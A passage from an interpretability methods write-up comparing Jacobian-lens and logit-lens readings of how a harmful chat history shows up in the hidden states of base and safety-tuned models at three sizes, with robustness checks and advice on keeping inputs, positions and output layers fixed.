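| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
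|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each model | +0.111 | +0.121 | +0.100 |
| One Jacobian lens from the original model | +0.136 | +0.302 | +0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | +0.052 | +0.035 |

The conclusion that the harmful history leaves a trace held at all three model sizes with a shared map. With the logit lens, it held at 4B and 7B, though the contrast shrank by more than half. At 0.5B the contrast disappeared (95% interval −0.017 to 0.005), so the result for the smallest model depends on the Jacobian lens alone. Refitting the 4B lenses on three other samples of text barely changed the contrast, which ranged from 0.117 to 0.123. Using the top 10 tokens instead of the top 20 roughly halved the contrast, as expected from a list half as long, but it stayed positive at every size.

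The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. At 4B, the shared map gives a contrast 2.5 times as large as the separate maps. One possible reason is that safety training changed the later layers so that they pass on less of the harmful content. The separate maps would include that change, but the shared map would miss it because it was fitted to the original model. Another possible reason is that the shared map fits the two models unequally well.

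These checks used one training run per size, and the intervals reflect only variation between prompts. The readings for each model also used its own final normalisation, unembedding matrix and written answer. If one model tends to name the crime when it refuses and the other says only "I can't help with that", their readings could differ because of the words already in each answer. Yang and colleagues kept each model's answer the same when they changed lenses, but didn't give both models the same answer.

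### What to hold fixed

Both models should get the same text, including any answer. The easiest way to do this is to save one answer and feed it to both, instead of letting each model write its own. Chat formatting can also affect the comparison, because a base model may have had few examples of the markers that separate speakers in its training data. Repeating the comparison on plain text would show whether the formatting matters.

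Readings from the two runs should come from the same words, chosen in advance. A position such as "halfway through the answer" can fall on different words when the answers differ. The choice of positions also affects averages, because the traces that Minder and colleagues found were strongest in the first few tokens.

A sensible starting point is to apply the base model's lens map to both models. A second comparison, with a map fitted to each model, also includes changes in how the later layers respond. If the two comparisons disagree, refitting the lens on the same model with different text shows how much disagreement fitting alone can produce.

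The first comparison should also use the base model's unembedding matrix and final normalisation for both models, so that any change in the reading comes from the hidden states. The fine-tuned model's own output layer is the right choice for finding out what that model would predict, which is why the transferred tuned lens used Vicuna's. Reading both models' hidden states through both output layers splits a change in a logit into contributions from the hidden states and the output layer, as it does for pretraining checkpoints.
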